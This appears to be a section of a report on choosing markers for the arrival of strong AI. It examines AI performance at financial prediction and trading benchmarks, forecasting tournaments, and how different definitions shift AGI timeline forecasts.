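
A machine that matched an ordinary adult in every kind of mental work would be strong AI, but an ordinary adult would almost certainly fail to beat the market across hundreds of instruments for five years.

Many specialists do poorly too. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), reproduces a 1992 list that puts stock brokers among the professions whose experts perform badly, along with astrologers and polygraph judges. Weather forecasters and chess masters are among the good performers. Feedback explains much of the difference. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas people in some occupations get little reliable feedback. Sotala also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about how far to trust experts. They agreed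 that predicting the future value of individual stocks has practically zero validity, meaning that the available clues have almost no stable relationship to what happens next. This evidence doesn't cover amateur traders, but it offers an explanation for their failure other than a lack of intelligence.

People can be good forecasters in other fields. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best participants predicted political events more accurately than intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts of events 300 days away were better than other participants' forecasts of events 100 days away. Trading is harder because a good forecast earns nothing if the price already reflects it.

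Predicting markets is therefore not necessary for strong AI, and a machine's failure to do it is very weak evidence that strong AI has not begun. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that strong AI exists, and that the probability of some machine meeting the marker is 10 per cent if it exists and 5 per cent if it does not. If no machine meets the marker, the observer's probability that strong AI exists falls only to about 49 per cent.

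Defenders can reply that the marker was meant for AI beyond the human level, since Mollick writes about a superhuman AI and Tyler about superintelligence. On this reading, an ordinary adult should fail the test, because passing it means outperforming the combined judgement of the world's traders. The reply is fair, but it makes the marker a sign of a later stage, and strong AI could exist for years before any machine met it.

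If only generally intelligent machines could meet the marker, it could still provide a latest possible date for the start of strong AI. Tyler's own example counts against this, since Simons was making billions from computer trading by 2005. Legg and Hutter make the broader point that memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but turned out to be trivial for machines. Defenders of the marker could exclude narrow systems by banning very fast trading and requiring long-range forecasts about unrelated instruments, so that success would depend more on understanding the world, but this would also remove most of the independent bets. A system that was right on 55 per cent of 25 such forecasts a year would need 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

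## How AI systems have done at predicting markets

Medallion, a hedge fund that trades by computer, has already beaten the market for three decades. Renaissance Technologies, founded by James Simons, runs the fund. According to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, Medallion earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. After fees, it had one losing year, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund’s Success*.

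Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California Los Angeles, calculated that $100 compounding at Medallion's returns would have become about $400 million by the end of 2018. In the US stock market it would have become $1,910. Even an investor who switched every month to whichever of shares or Treasury bills was about to do better would have ended with only $331,288. The $400 million is hypothetical, because it ignores fees and Medallion pays out large sums every year to keep the fund at about $10 billion. But a marker would measure the yearly returns, and Cornell could not explain those by any known kind of risk.

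### Why nobody calls Medallion's software strong AI

Medallion's record would satisfy most versions of the financial marker in length, size and number of positions, but its edge on each trade seems to be tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 per cent of its millions of trades. In a million equal and independent bets, that would mean 507,500 wins and 492,500 losses, a surplus of 15,000. Luck typically moves such a surplus by about 1,000 either way, so a losing year would be almost impossible. Real trades are less independent, so the true risk of a losing year is higher.

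Medallion holds thousands of positions at once and keeps them for two weeks at most. Finding small, short-lived patterns in prices takes excellent statistical work, and people do much of it. Renaissance employs dozens of researchers with doctorates. Nothing public suggests that the software could choose its own research questions or do any other kind of work.

Some of the return may not come from prediction. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University who commented on Cornell's paper, thinks Renaissance must have found a way to trade very cheaply. Gregory Zuckerman, whose 2019 book published the fund's returns, stresses that Medallion can borrow a lot of money at low cost, which multiplies its gains. A consultant quoted by Whyte would compare Medallion with high-speed trading firms rather than investment funds.

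Renaissance's other funds show how narrow Medallion's success is. In 2018, when Medallion gained 76 per cent, the two funds open to outside investors gained 8.5 and 3.2 per cent. Those funds follow different strategies from Medallion, probably because Medallion's cannot absorb much more money. If the firm had a machine with a general understanding of markets, it would probably help those funds too. A marker based on excess return alone would therefore wrongly count Medallion as strong AI.

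### Aidyia and other AI funds

Aidyia, Goertzel's firm in Hong Kong, described its technology as AGI. Its fund is therefore a closer test of the idea than Medallion, whose owners never claimed to be building a general intelligence. Goertzel told Wan, in *Hong Kong start-up to bet millions on hedge fund*, that Aidyia would start trading US shares with real money in June. The start was evidently delayed, because Wired reported in late January 2016 that the company had launched the fund the week before.

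The system combined several prediction programs. One used a method modelled on evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate rules, keeps the best and varies them. Another used probabilistic logic, which draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Each day, the programs made separate predictions and then voted on what to trade, according to 7wData's *No humans required*, which reproduces Wired's text.

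Sources differ on the fund's return. IEET's *Ben Goertzel Feature Article in WIRED* (2016) gives 2 per cent on the first day, while Best Practice AI's *Aidyia fully automates hedge fund trading using genetic evolutionary and other algorithms* gives 2 per cent over two years. The first version is almost certainly right. Wired got the figure from Goertzel and published it about a week after the launch, so it cannot cover two years of trading. A later account by Marr, a business writer, also gives 2 per cent on the first day. Best Practice AI cites no source and probably misreported the original figure, though the fund could have returned 2 per cent over both periods.

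Whichever version is right, the first-day gain is little evidence of how well the system predicts markets. Wired itself called it neither impressive nor statistically relevant. Aidyia does not appear to have published a longer record, and how its fund ended is unclear. Funds with good results usually advertise them, at least while they want investors, though a missing record does not prove failure.

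Sentient Technologies, a San Francisco company with $143 million in funding, also ran a fund that used evolutionary algorithms to trade shares. It bet equal amounts on some shares rising and others falling, so that its returns would not depend on the direction of the whole market. According to BloombergQuint's *AI Hedge Fund Is Said to Liquidate After Less Than Two Years*, the fund gained 4 per cent in 2017, made nothing the following year and then closed.

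Goertzel has since become more modest about machines' abilities in markets. In CoinDesk's *The human brain's edge is fading* (2026), he says that AI systems such as his Quantium project are good at predicting bitcoin's volatility, but people are still better at long-term strategy. He expects machines to overtake people in about two years. A system can forecast volatility well without knowing whether the price will rise or fall.

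*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu counted a fund as AI-driven if its description said that it used AI to predict prices or produce trading signals. Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month. Since then, the difference has been statistically indistinguishable from zero.

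The early advantage probably came from the AI and not just from better managers, because AI funds also beat other funds run by the same firms, by about 0.35 points a month. The advantage faded for early and late adopters alike. Crowding into the same trades does not seem to be the reason, because the AI funds followed unusually varied strategies. The average correlation between the returns of two AI funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. This is some evidence against the fear that AI funds will all converge on the same positions, although funds built on the same few language models may behave differently from the older funds that make up most of this record.

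### Models that have already read the answers

Researchers usually test a trading strategy by running it on past prices, which is called backtesting. This is unreliable for language models because of look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecaster on events whose outcome it has already seen. ThinkAdvisor (2026) gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The model's training data include many descriptions of that month's crash, so it can "predict" the crash from memory.

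Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu tested for memorisation directly in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) by asking a language model to recall past values of economic and financial series. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced figures from before its training cut-off almost exactly. Telling it to use only what people knew at the time did not prevent this, and neither did masking (hiding names and dates). Masking fails because the remaining details often identify the company. For example, a model can recognise Tesla from a description of an electric-car maker whose chief executive has just bought Twitter.

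Recall of this kind makes a good backtest impossible to interpret, because the researcher cannot tell whether a correct answer came from skill or memory. The problem also affects studies that only ask a model to read the news. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) had ChatGPT classify news as good or bad and used the share of good news to forecast the whole US market. An investor who followed these forecasts would have had a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. The paper responds to the charge of look-ahead bias by arguing that nobody trained ChatGPT on future returns and that word meanings change little over time. This is not very convincing, since a model can learn what happened after a piece of news without being trained to trade.

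In *Large Language Models* (2024), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that economists can manage the leak by choosing their models and research designs carefully. The simplest design is to use only events from after the training cut-off. Lopez-Lira and Tang did this in the best-known study of headlines, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first circulated in 2023. They gave ChatGPT headlines about individual companies and asked whether each was good, bad or unclear news for the share price. They scored the answers as 1, −1 or 0 and compared the scores with the returns that followed.

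GPT-4 predicted the market's first reaction to news very well. During that reaction, portfolios built from its scores moved in the predicted direction on about 90 per cent of days. Nobody could have earned the return from this, because prices had moved before an investor could trade on the headline. The scores also predicted a smaller drift afterwards, mainly for small companies and for bad news. Shares in small companies are expensive to trade, and profiting from bad news usually means borrowing shares to sell them, so costs would take much of the gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the strategy's returns fell as more investors adopted language models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*.

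This is good evidence that language models can predict some returns, and it counts against financial prediction as a marker of strong AI. GPT-4 was far from strong AI, and judging whether a headline is good news takes ordinary reading skill. The judgments were valuable because GPT-4 could make them quickly for thousands of companies.

Other inputs gave worse results. *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023) tested ChatGPT on predicting share movements from tweets and past prices. ChatGPT did worse than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that long predates language models. Prompting it to reason step by step did not reliably help.

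### Trading after the training cut-off

Several groups have since had language models manage whole portfolios. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade shares in 20 large American companies once a day. They chose March to June 2025, after the models' training cut-offs, so that the models could not trade on remembered prices. They had found that GPT-5, without a search tool, could correctly describe how Apple's shares had moved in 2021.

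*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) removed the risk by testing 21 models on prices and news as they arrived. The models divided simulated money between cash and the shares of 15 large American companies. Separately, they traded ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on questions such as whether the US will enter a recession. In Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1, models trade with real money.

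| Test | Instruments | Length | Passive benchmark | Costs | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 20 large US shares | 82 trading days | 0.4% | None | −2.8% to 2.5% |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 15 large US shares | 50 trading days | None reported | None | 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 10 event contracts | 50 trading days | None reported | None | −57.6% to 20.5% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Cryptocurrency futures | Just over two weeks | None | Real | −59% to 22% |
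| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | US shares | Two weeks | None | Real | Winner 12% |

StockBench is the only one of these with a proper benchmark, buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them. Its abstract says that most models struggled to beat this, while its discussion of the results says that most succeeded. The reported returns narrowly support the second statement, since eight of the 13 models beat the benchmark's return of 0.4 per cent. The margins were also small compared with the variation between identical runs. Kimi K2, ranked first for its combination of return and risk, beat the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of its return was 1.7 points.

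The choice of dates and shares mattered more than the choice of model. Every model did worse than the benchmark from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better than it from May to August, when the market rose. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, moved from last place to first. Kimi K2 gained 3.2 per cent with a list of 10 shares but lost 4.6 per cent with a list of five.

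In LiveTradeBench all 21 models made money on shares, which sounds impressive until one looks at the market. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, rose by about 5 per cent over the same dates, and only four models gained more than that. GPT-4.1 did best, with 6.3 per cent and an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 trading days that gives a t-statistic of

2.64 × √(50 ÷ 252) ≈ 1.2,

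well short of the usual minimum of 2, and it makes no allowance for the rising market or for picking the best of 21 models.

To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues also recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect some days late. If the decisions had no value, the delay should not matter. The delay reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2 per cent, while a two-day delay slightly improved returns on shares. The models were therefore using current news on Polymarket, but 17 of the 21 still lost money there.

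A language model's score on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers, had almost no correlation with its return on shares (0.054) and a negative correlation with its return on Polymarket (−0.38). Yu and colleagues conclude that general ability does not carry over to trading. They may be right, but the test was so short that luck accounts for most of the ranking by return, so the correlation would be weak even if better models were better traders.

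Alpha Arena has the most realistic conditions, but its results are the least informative. In season 1, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders bet more money than they put up. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to see whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. DeepSeek was leading partway through with a gain of 46 per cent, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, but its gain had shrunk to 5 per cent by the time the season ended on 3 November 2025.

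ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* ranks Qwen3 Max first, with a final balance of $12,231, and GPT-5 last, with $4,126. By its figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly larger loss for GPT-5, at 63 per cent.

A different model won the next contest, season 1.5, which ended in early December 2025. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner, a version of xAI's Grok, gained an average of 12 per cent across four competitions and made money in all of them. An older Grok had lost 58 per cent a month earlier. The new model may have been a much better trader, but two weeks of trading is too short to tell. According to ThinkAdvisor, Nof1 was still preparing season two in May 2026. ThinkAdvisor also observes that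 such contests tend to be brief, perhaps because the models mostly lose money.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that an AI agent's up-to-the-minute assessments of companies predicted their share returns. If others can repeat this result over several years and after costs, it will matter more than any of the contests.

### The only long test

None of these trials lasted long enough to separate skill from luck. The only test of language models that covers a long enough period is a backtest. For *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER, a testing system that covers American shares from 2004 to 2024. It charges a commission on each trade. It includes companies that later disappeared from the stock exchange, because testing only the surviving companies makes any strategy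 look better than it was.

Li and colleagues first retested FinMem, a trading agent built on a language model. Its developers had reported a gain of 62 per cent on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023, while the shares themselves fell 20 per cent. In the retest over the same dates, FinMem gained 20 per cent with one version of GPT-4o and 5 per cent with another. Both results were still far better than holding Tesla, but on Amazon shares FinMem gained 3 per cent with one version and lost 20 per cent with the other.

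The advantage disappeared in the wider test. On 91 shares chosen at random, buying and holding returned 6.7 per cent a year, while a second agent, FinAgent, returned 4.5 per cent and FinMem lost 0.1 per cent. FinAgent did beat buying and holding on shares that had recently risen, returning 14.0 per cent a year against 9.9, but it took so much risk that its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10 against 0.38. ARIMA, a forecasting formula from the 1970s, earned almost as much as FinAgent on those shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.54. The agents took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell.

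The language models had probably read about most of the twenty years in this test, and memory of the outcomes should have helped the agents. They still did worse than an investor who did nothing, so look-ahead bias, normally a serious objection to such a test, strengthens the result here. The test is weaker evidence about current systems, because it used GPT-4o and a model of late 2026 might trade much better.

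### Forecasting events and beating prices

Language models have done much better at forecasting events. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks models and people for the probabilities of future events and compares their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend, it expected models to catch up in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since those figures, so the gap may already have closed.

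An AI system won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which machines and people forecast the same questions. The win is evidence of judgement across many subjects, which the financial marker is meant to detect. But the cup ranks forecasters against one another and doesn't require them to bet against a market price.

In a market, an accurate forecast is profitable only if it differs from the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a central bank cuts interest rates costs 70 cents. If a forecaster correctly gives the cut a 70 per cent chance, buying the contract earns nothing on average. Someone who copied market prices all year could have an excellent Brier score and make no profit.

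The best direct comparison between an AI system and a market is in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from the AI laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The system searches the news, produces several forecasts and reconciles them. It equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it was less accurate than the market price on a harder set of questions taken from busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the price gave better results than the price alone, so the system had some information that traders had missed. Whether anyone could make money from it depends on costs and on how much they could bet before moving the price.

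In LiveTradeBench, models could read the news sensibly and still make a bad trade. On 13 October 2025, most of them switched to betting on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine after two seemingly encouraging news stories, but the price barely moved and they gained nothing. They profited four days later, when the Ukrainian president visited the White House and the price rose until the next day.

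AI systems have had similar results in sports betting. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports on KellyBench, a test in which the company General Reasoning had eight leading AI systems bet on a re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League season. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lost money, even though they were given detailed statistics on teams and past matches. The season had ended about two years earlier, so some of the results may also have been in their training data.

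### Secret systems and fading returns

The owner of a system that beat market prices would have good reasons to hide it. Renaissance has kept Medallion's methods secret for decades. Harvey thinks this is largely because the firm pays its staff so well that they seldom leave, whereas ideas spread quickly between funds with high staff turnover. The firm has also gone to court to protect its methods, and it stopped accepting outside money in 1993, so it doesn't need to persuade new investors.

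*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, measured how returns from a strategy change after it is published. It covered strategies based on 97 characteristics of companies that academic studies had found to predict share returns. It compared each strategy's returns in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication. Returns were on average 26 per cent lower in the second period than in the first, and 58 per cent lower in the third than in the first. A strategy that earned 10 per cent a year in the first period would therefore earn, on average, 7.4 per cent in the second and 4.2 per cent in the third.

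Investors reading the study cannot have caused the first drop, because the study had not yet appeared. McLean and Pontiff treat that drop as an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical fluke. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the strategy and traded on it. Some of the return survived publication, perhaps because certain shares are too costly to trade.

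Secrecy also distorts studies of AI funds. Chen, Sialm and Xu could identify a fund as AI-driven only if its description said so. A successful fund that kept quiet about using AI would have counted as an ordinary fund, making the ordinary funds look better and the AI funds look worse. The average advantage of zero since 2017 therefore applies only to funds that disclosed their use of AI, and a few very good systems could exist unknown to outsiders.

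Outsiders may see a fund's record late and learn little from it, even when it is published. Medallion's yearly returns became widely known only with Zuckerman's book in 2019, more than thirty years after the fund began. Cornell then had 31 years of figures, advice from leading financial economists and the results of two sister funds for comparison, but still could not work out how Renaissance had earned those returns.

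## How the choice of marker changes the date

Comparing forecasts that the same or similar people made about different markers is the best way to see how much of the disagreement over dates comes from the choice of marker.

### "Weakly general" and "general" AI

Two Metaculus questions, each with more than 1,700 forecasters, make it possible to compare dates under different markers. In late October 2026 the median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. Each question requires a single system that meets four criteria. The criteria in the table come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the weakly general question, and from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general question on the prediction market Manifold.

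| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what an ambiguous word refers to | 90% on average in a large set of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each |
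| Mathematics or programming | The level of the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school test | 90% of interview-level programming problems, counting only one answer to each |
| Games or robotics | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment |

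The human standards differ too. A typical college-educated person should find all four of the weakly general criteria easy, while the general criteria need only be ones that "at least some humans" can meet. The early version of the weakly general question called its target "Artificial General Intelligence", so the same achievement now has a lesser label.

The model car is the most likely reason for the later date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that robotics is lagging and that this criterion could be harder to meet than doing remote jobs. Conversation is probably not the obstacle, since forecasters of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet expect a machine to pass its two-hour test before 2030, while the median forecast for general AI is November 2030. The other two criteria are written tests, on which language models have improved quickly.

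The general question would miss a strong AI that could do everything except build the car. It could also give a false alarm. 80,000 Hours points out that the question has no criterion for long projects or new scientific ideas, so a model could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Forecasters also have to predict how people will apply the criteria. The middle half of the weakly general forecast runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, and its lower end had already passed by late October. This can happen because the official date is the day someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges accept it later. The forecast therefore implies about a one in four chance that such a system was already public. A developer's credible statement can settle the question, and if people disagree, the question's author and two experts he has chosen vote. Outsiders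 therefore cannot always check the date for themselves.

Metaculus's median forecasts have moved a good deal. In June 2026, they were 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. By October, the weakly general date was more than nine months earlier and the general date more than two years earlier. The weakly general date had still hardly changed from a year before, when *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median of 17 October 2027. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, but that month passed with the question still open.

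The medians for the two questions differ by three years and two months. That is more than the summer's news moved either forecast, but much less than the range of the general question's forecast, whose middle half spans eight years and seven months, from March 2028 to October 2036. Agreement on that question's four criteria would therefore still leave a wide range of dates.

### The 2050 median

The marker makes a larger difference in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

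- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked its panel how likely most panellists were to agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in which year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and the year 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, but chose 2047.

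The year 2050 applies only if the panel does agree before 2100. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply a chance of about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

by 2050. The chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional figure is 62.5 per cent, which is about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions do not have to come from the same expert.

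The definition could also give a late date even if strong AI came early. A laboratory might keep the system for its own use, as Mollick expects, or sell it at six times the cost of human labour. The panel might take years to agree. The wording is also not fully settled, because a footnote to the survey gives the standard as "top human performance" rather than the 90th percentile.

The same experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030. Using that time horizon as the marker would put the expected start of strong AI twenty years earlier than using the institute's definition. Both dates may be too late, because the experts' median forecast for the longest such horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured one of just over three hours before the survey closed.

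### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts found an even larger difference when it changed the wording of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers forecast when machines would outperform people at every task and when every occupation could be fully automated. According to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, the forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

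A newer survey shows the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents its results from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The gap between the two dates is now 56 years, down from 69.

The order of the dates makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. A consistent forecaster would expect all occupations to be automated no later than all tasks. The word "occupation" may make people think of employers, laws and customers who prefer a human, all of which delay the replacement of workers. But the question was about what would be technically possible, so those delays should not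 count. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers are not sure why the gap is so large, but think differences in the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, restates the survey's earlier milestone as carrying out "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is much easier than the milestone the survey actually used. Under the restated definition, a long wait for full automation would be reasonable, because most professions are easier to automate than all of them.

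Portfolio reports that the date for all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. The wording of the question therefore makes about three times as much difference as eight years of AI progress did. It also lets people quote whichever date they prefer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people report the all-tasks result far more often, and proposes combining the results from the two wordings into one estimate. This would prevent selective quotation, but the combined date would not correspond to any particular achievement.

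| What has to happen | When forecasters answered | Date with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| "General" AI | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| All tasks | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Near-universal superiority to professionals in non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
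| All occupations | December 2024 | 2098 |

The choice of marker affects the date less than the table suggests, because the forecasters also differ. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and nobody who replied had seen the models of 2025 and 2026. Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours.

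People also disagree when the standard is nearly the same. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, only a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2048. Their forecast predates ChatGPT, which may explain part of the difference. More recently, Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. That standard is at least roughly as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's, but Lin's date is more than twenty years earlier. He evidently expects much faster progress, and agreeing on a marker would not remove that difference.

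### Combining several criteria

Single markers fail partly because a machine can have one ability without the others. A composite criterion is meant to solve this by requiring many abilities at once.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, developed an early version from a 2009 workshop. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained test. Their practical goal, which they took from Nils Nilsson, was a system that people could teach to do any of thousands of human jobs. They listed 12 requirements for such a system, including the ability to take on new tasks without reprogramming. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would not have met this requirement because its developers would have had to change it substantially before it could work in a call centre.

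Adams and colleagues then arranged seven test scenarios as milestones on a map of human development from birth to adulthood. They did not require machines to reach the milestones in a fixed order. This makes the roadmap useful for comparing research programmes, but only reaching its end could date strong AI. They also passed on a warning that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest, so a machine that meets six of the 12 is not necessarily halfway to strong AI.

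More recent proposals score AI systems. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, who require a machine to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, following a model that psychologists developed from research on human intelligence. GPT-5, the best system they tested, scored 57 per cent.

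Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026, which also has ten parts, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. Its researchers propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to match the median person in all ten. They stress that current models are "jagged": better than most people at some things, such as mathematics, and far worse at others, such as learning from experience.

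Critics can object that somebody still has to choose the weights and the cut-off, and this is a serious problem for partial scores. A machine that scored 100 per cent on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory would total 90 per cent with equal weights, but only 70 if memory counted for 30 per cent. Even 70 might be generous, because someone who remembered nothing from one day to the next could hold few jobs. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore does not mean that it had covered 57 per cent of the distance to strong AI.

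The weights matter less as a machine improves, and at 100 per cent on every ability they make no difference at all. DeepMind's rule avoids weights from the start, but the machine's weakest ability then determines the date. The rule is also stricter than "median" suggests. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people who reached the median in all of them would be

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but many ordinary adults would still fail. Few people doubt that those adults have general intelligence, so a machine could have it too and not pass.

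The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. Adams and colleagues mention Howard Gardner's theory of eight kinds of intelligence, including musical and bodily intelligence. Even with an agreed list, the tests may not exist. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities where existing tests are weakest.

Decades of research on people can support a list of abilities, so composite criteria are not arbitrary, despite the objection. But the date still depends on which people the machine has to match and in how many areas, and reasonable researchers have already made different choices.

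### Jensen Huang's declarations

Remarks by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, show what can happen without an agreed marker. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had not required the company to keep that value forever. According to Kahn, Huang also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

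Fridman's test is at least based on something outsiders could observe, though investors' enthusiasm can make a weak company worth $1 billion for a while. But Huang named no company that had passed it.

Huang declared the arrival of AGI again in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a post quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he wrote that "AGI has arrived" and that Astra trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more coming online. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

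The replies used at least four other standards. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten things they thought AGI should be able to do, such as mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Most well-educated adults could not write such a screenplay, so that item requires more than human-level ability.

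Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that AI "absolutely" had not reached the level of a well-educated adult. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to another music service, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. This is a fair example of limited autonomy, but Huang was praising a different model. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, applied Huang's own test from March and said the result would remain hypothetical until an agent builds a billion-dollar business.

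The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang, but only because its definition of AGI requires much less. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes the initial stage of AGI as a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision". By the definition used in this report, such a system would be neither general nor human-level.

More testing of Astra would not have settled this argument, because the participants mostly disagreed about what to test for. Companies can also be tempted to choose a definition that benefits them financially. Nvidia sells the processors, and the date of AGI once had contractual consequences for OpenAI. Kahn cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition could include a popular but narrow product, and it would exclude a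 strong AI that its owner gave away.

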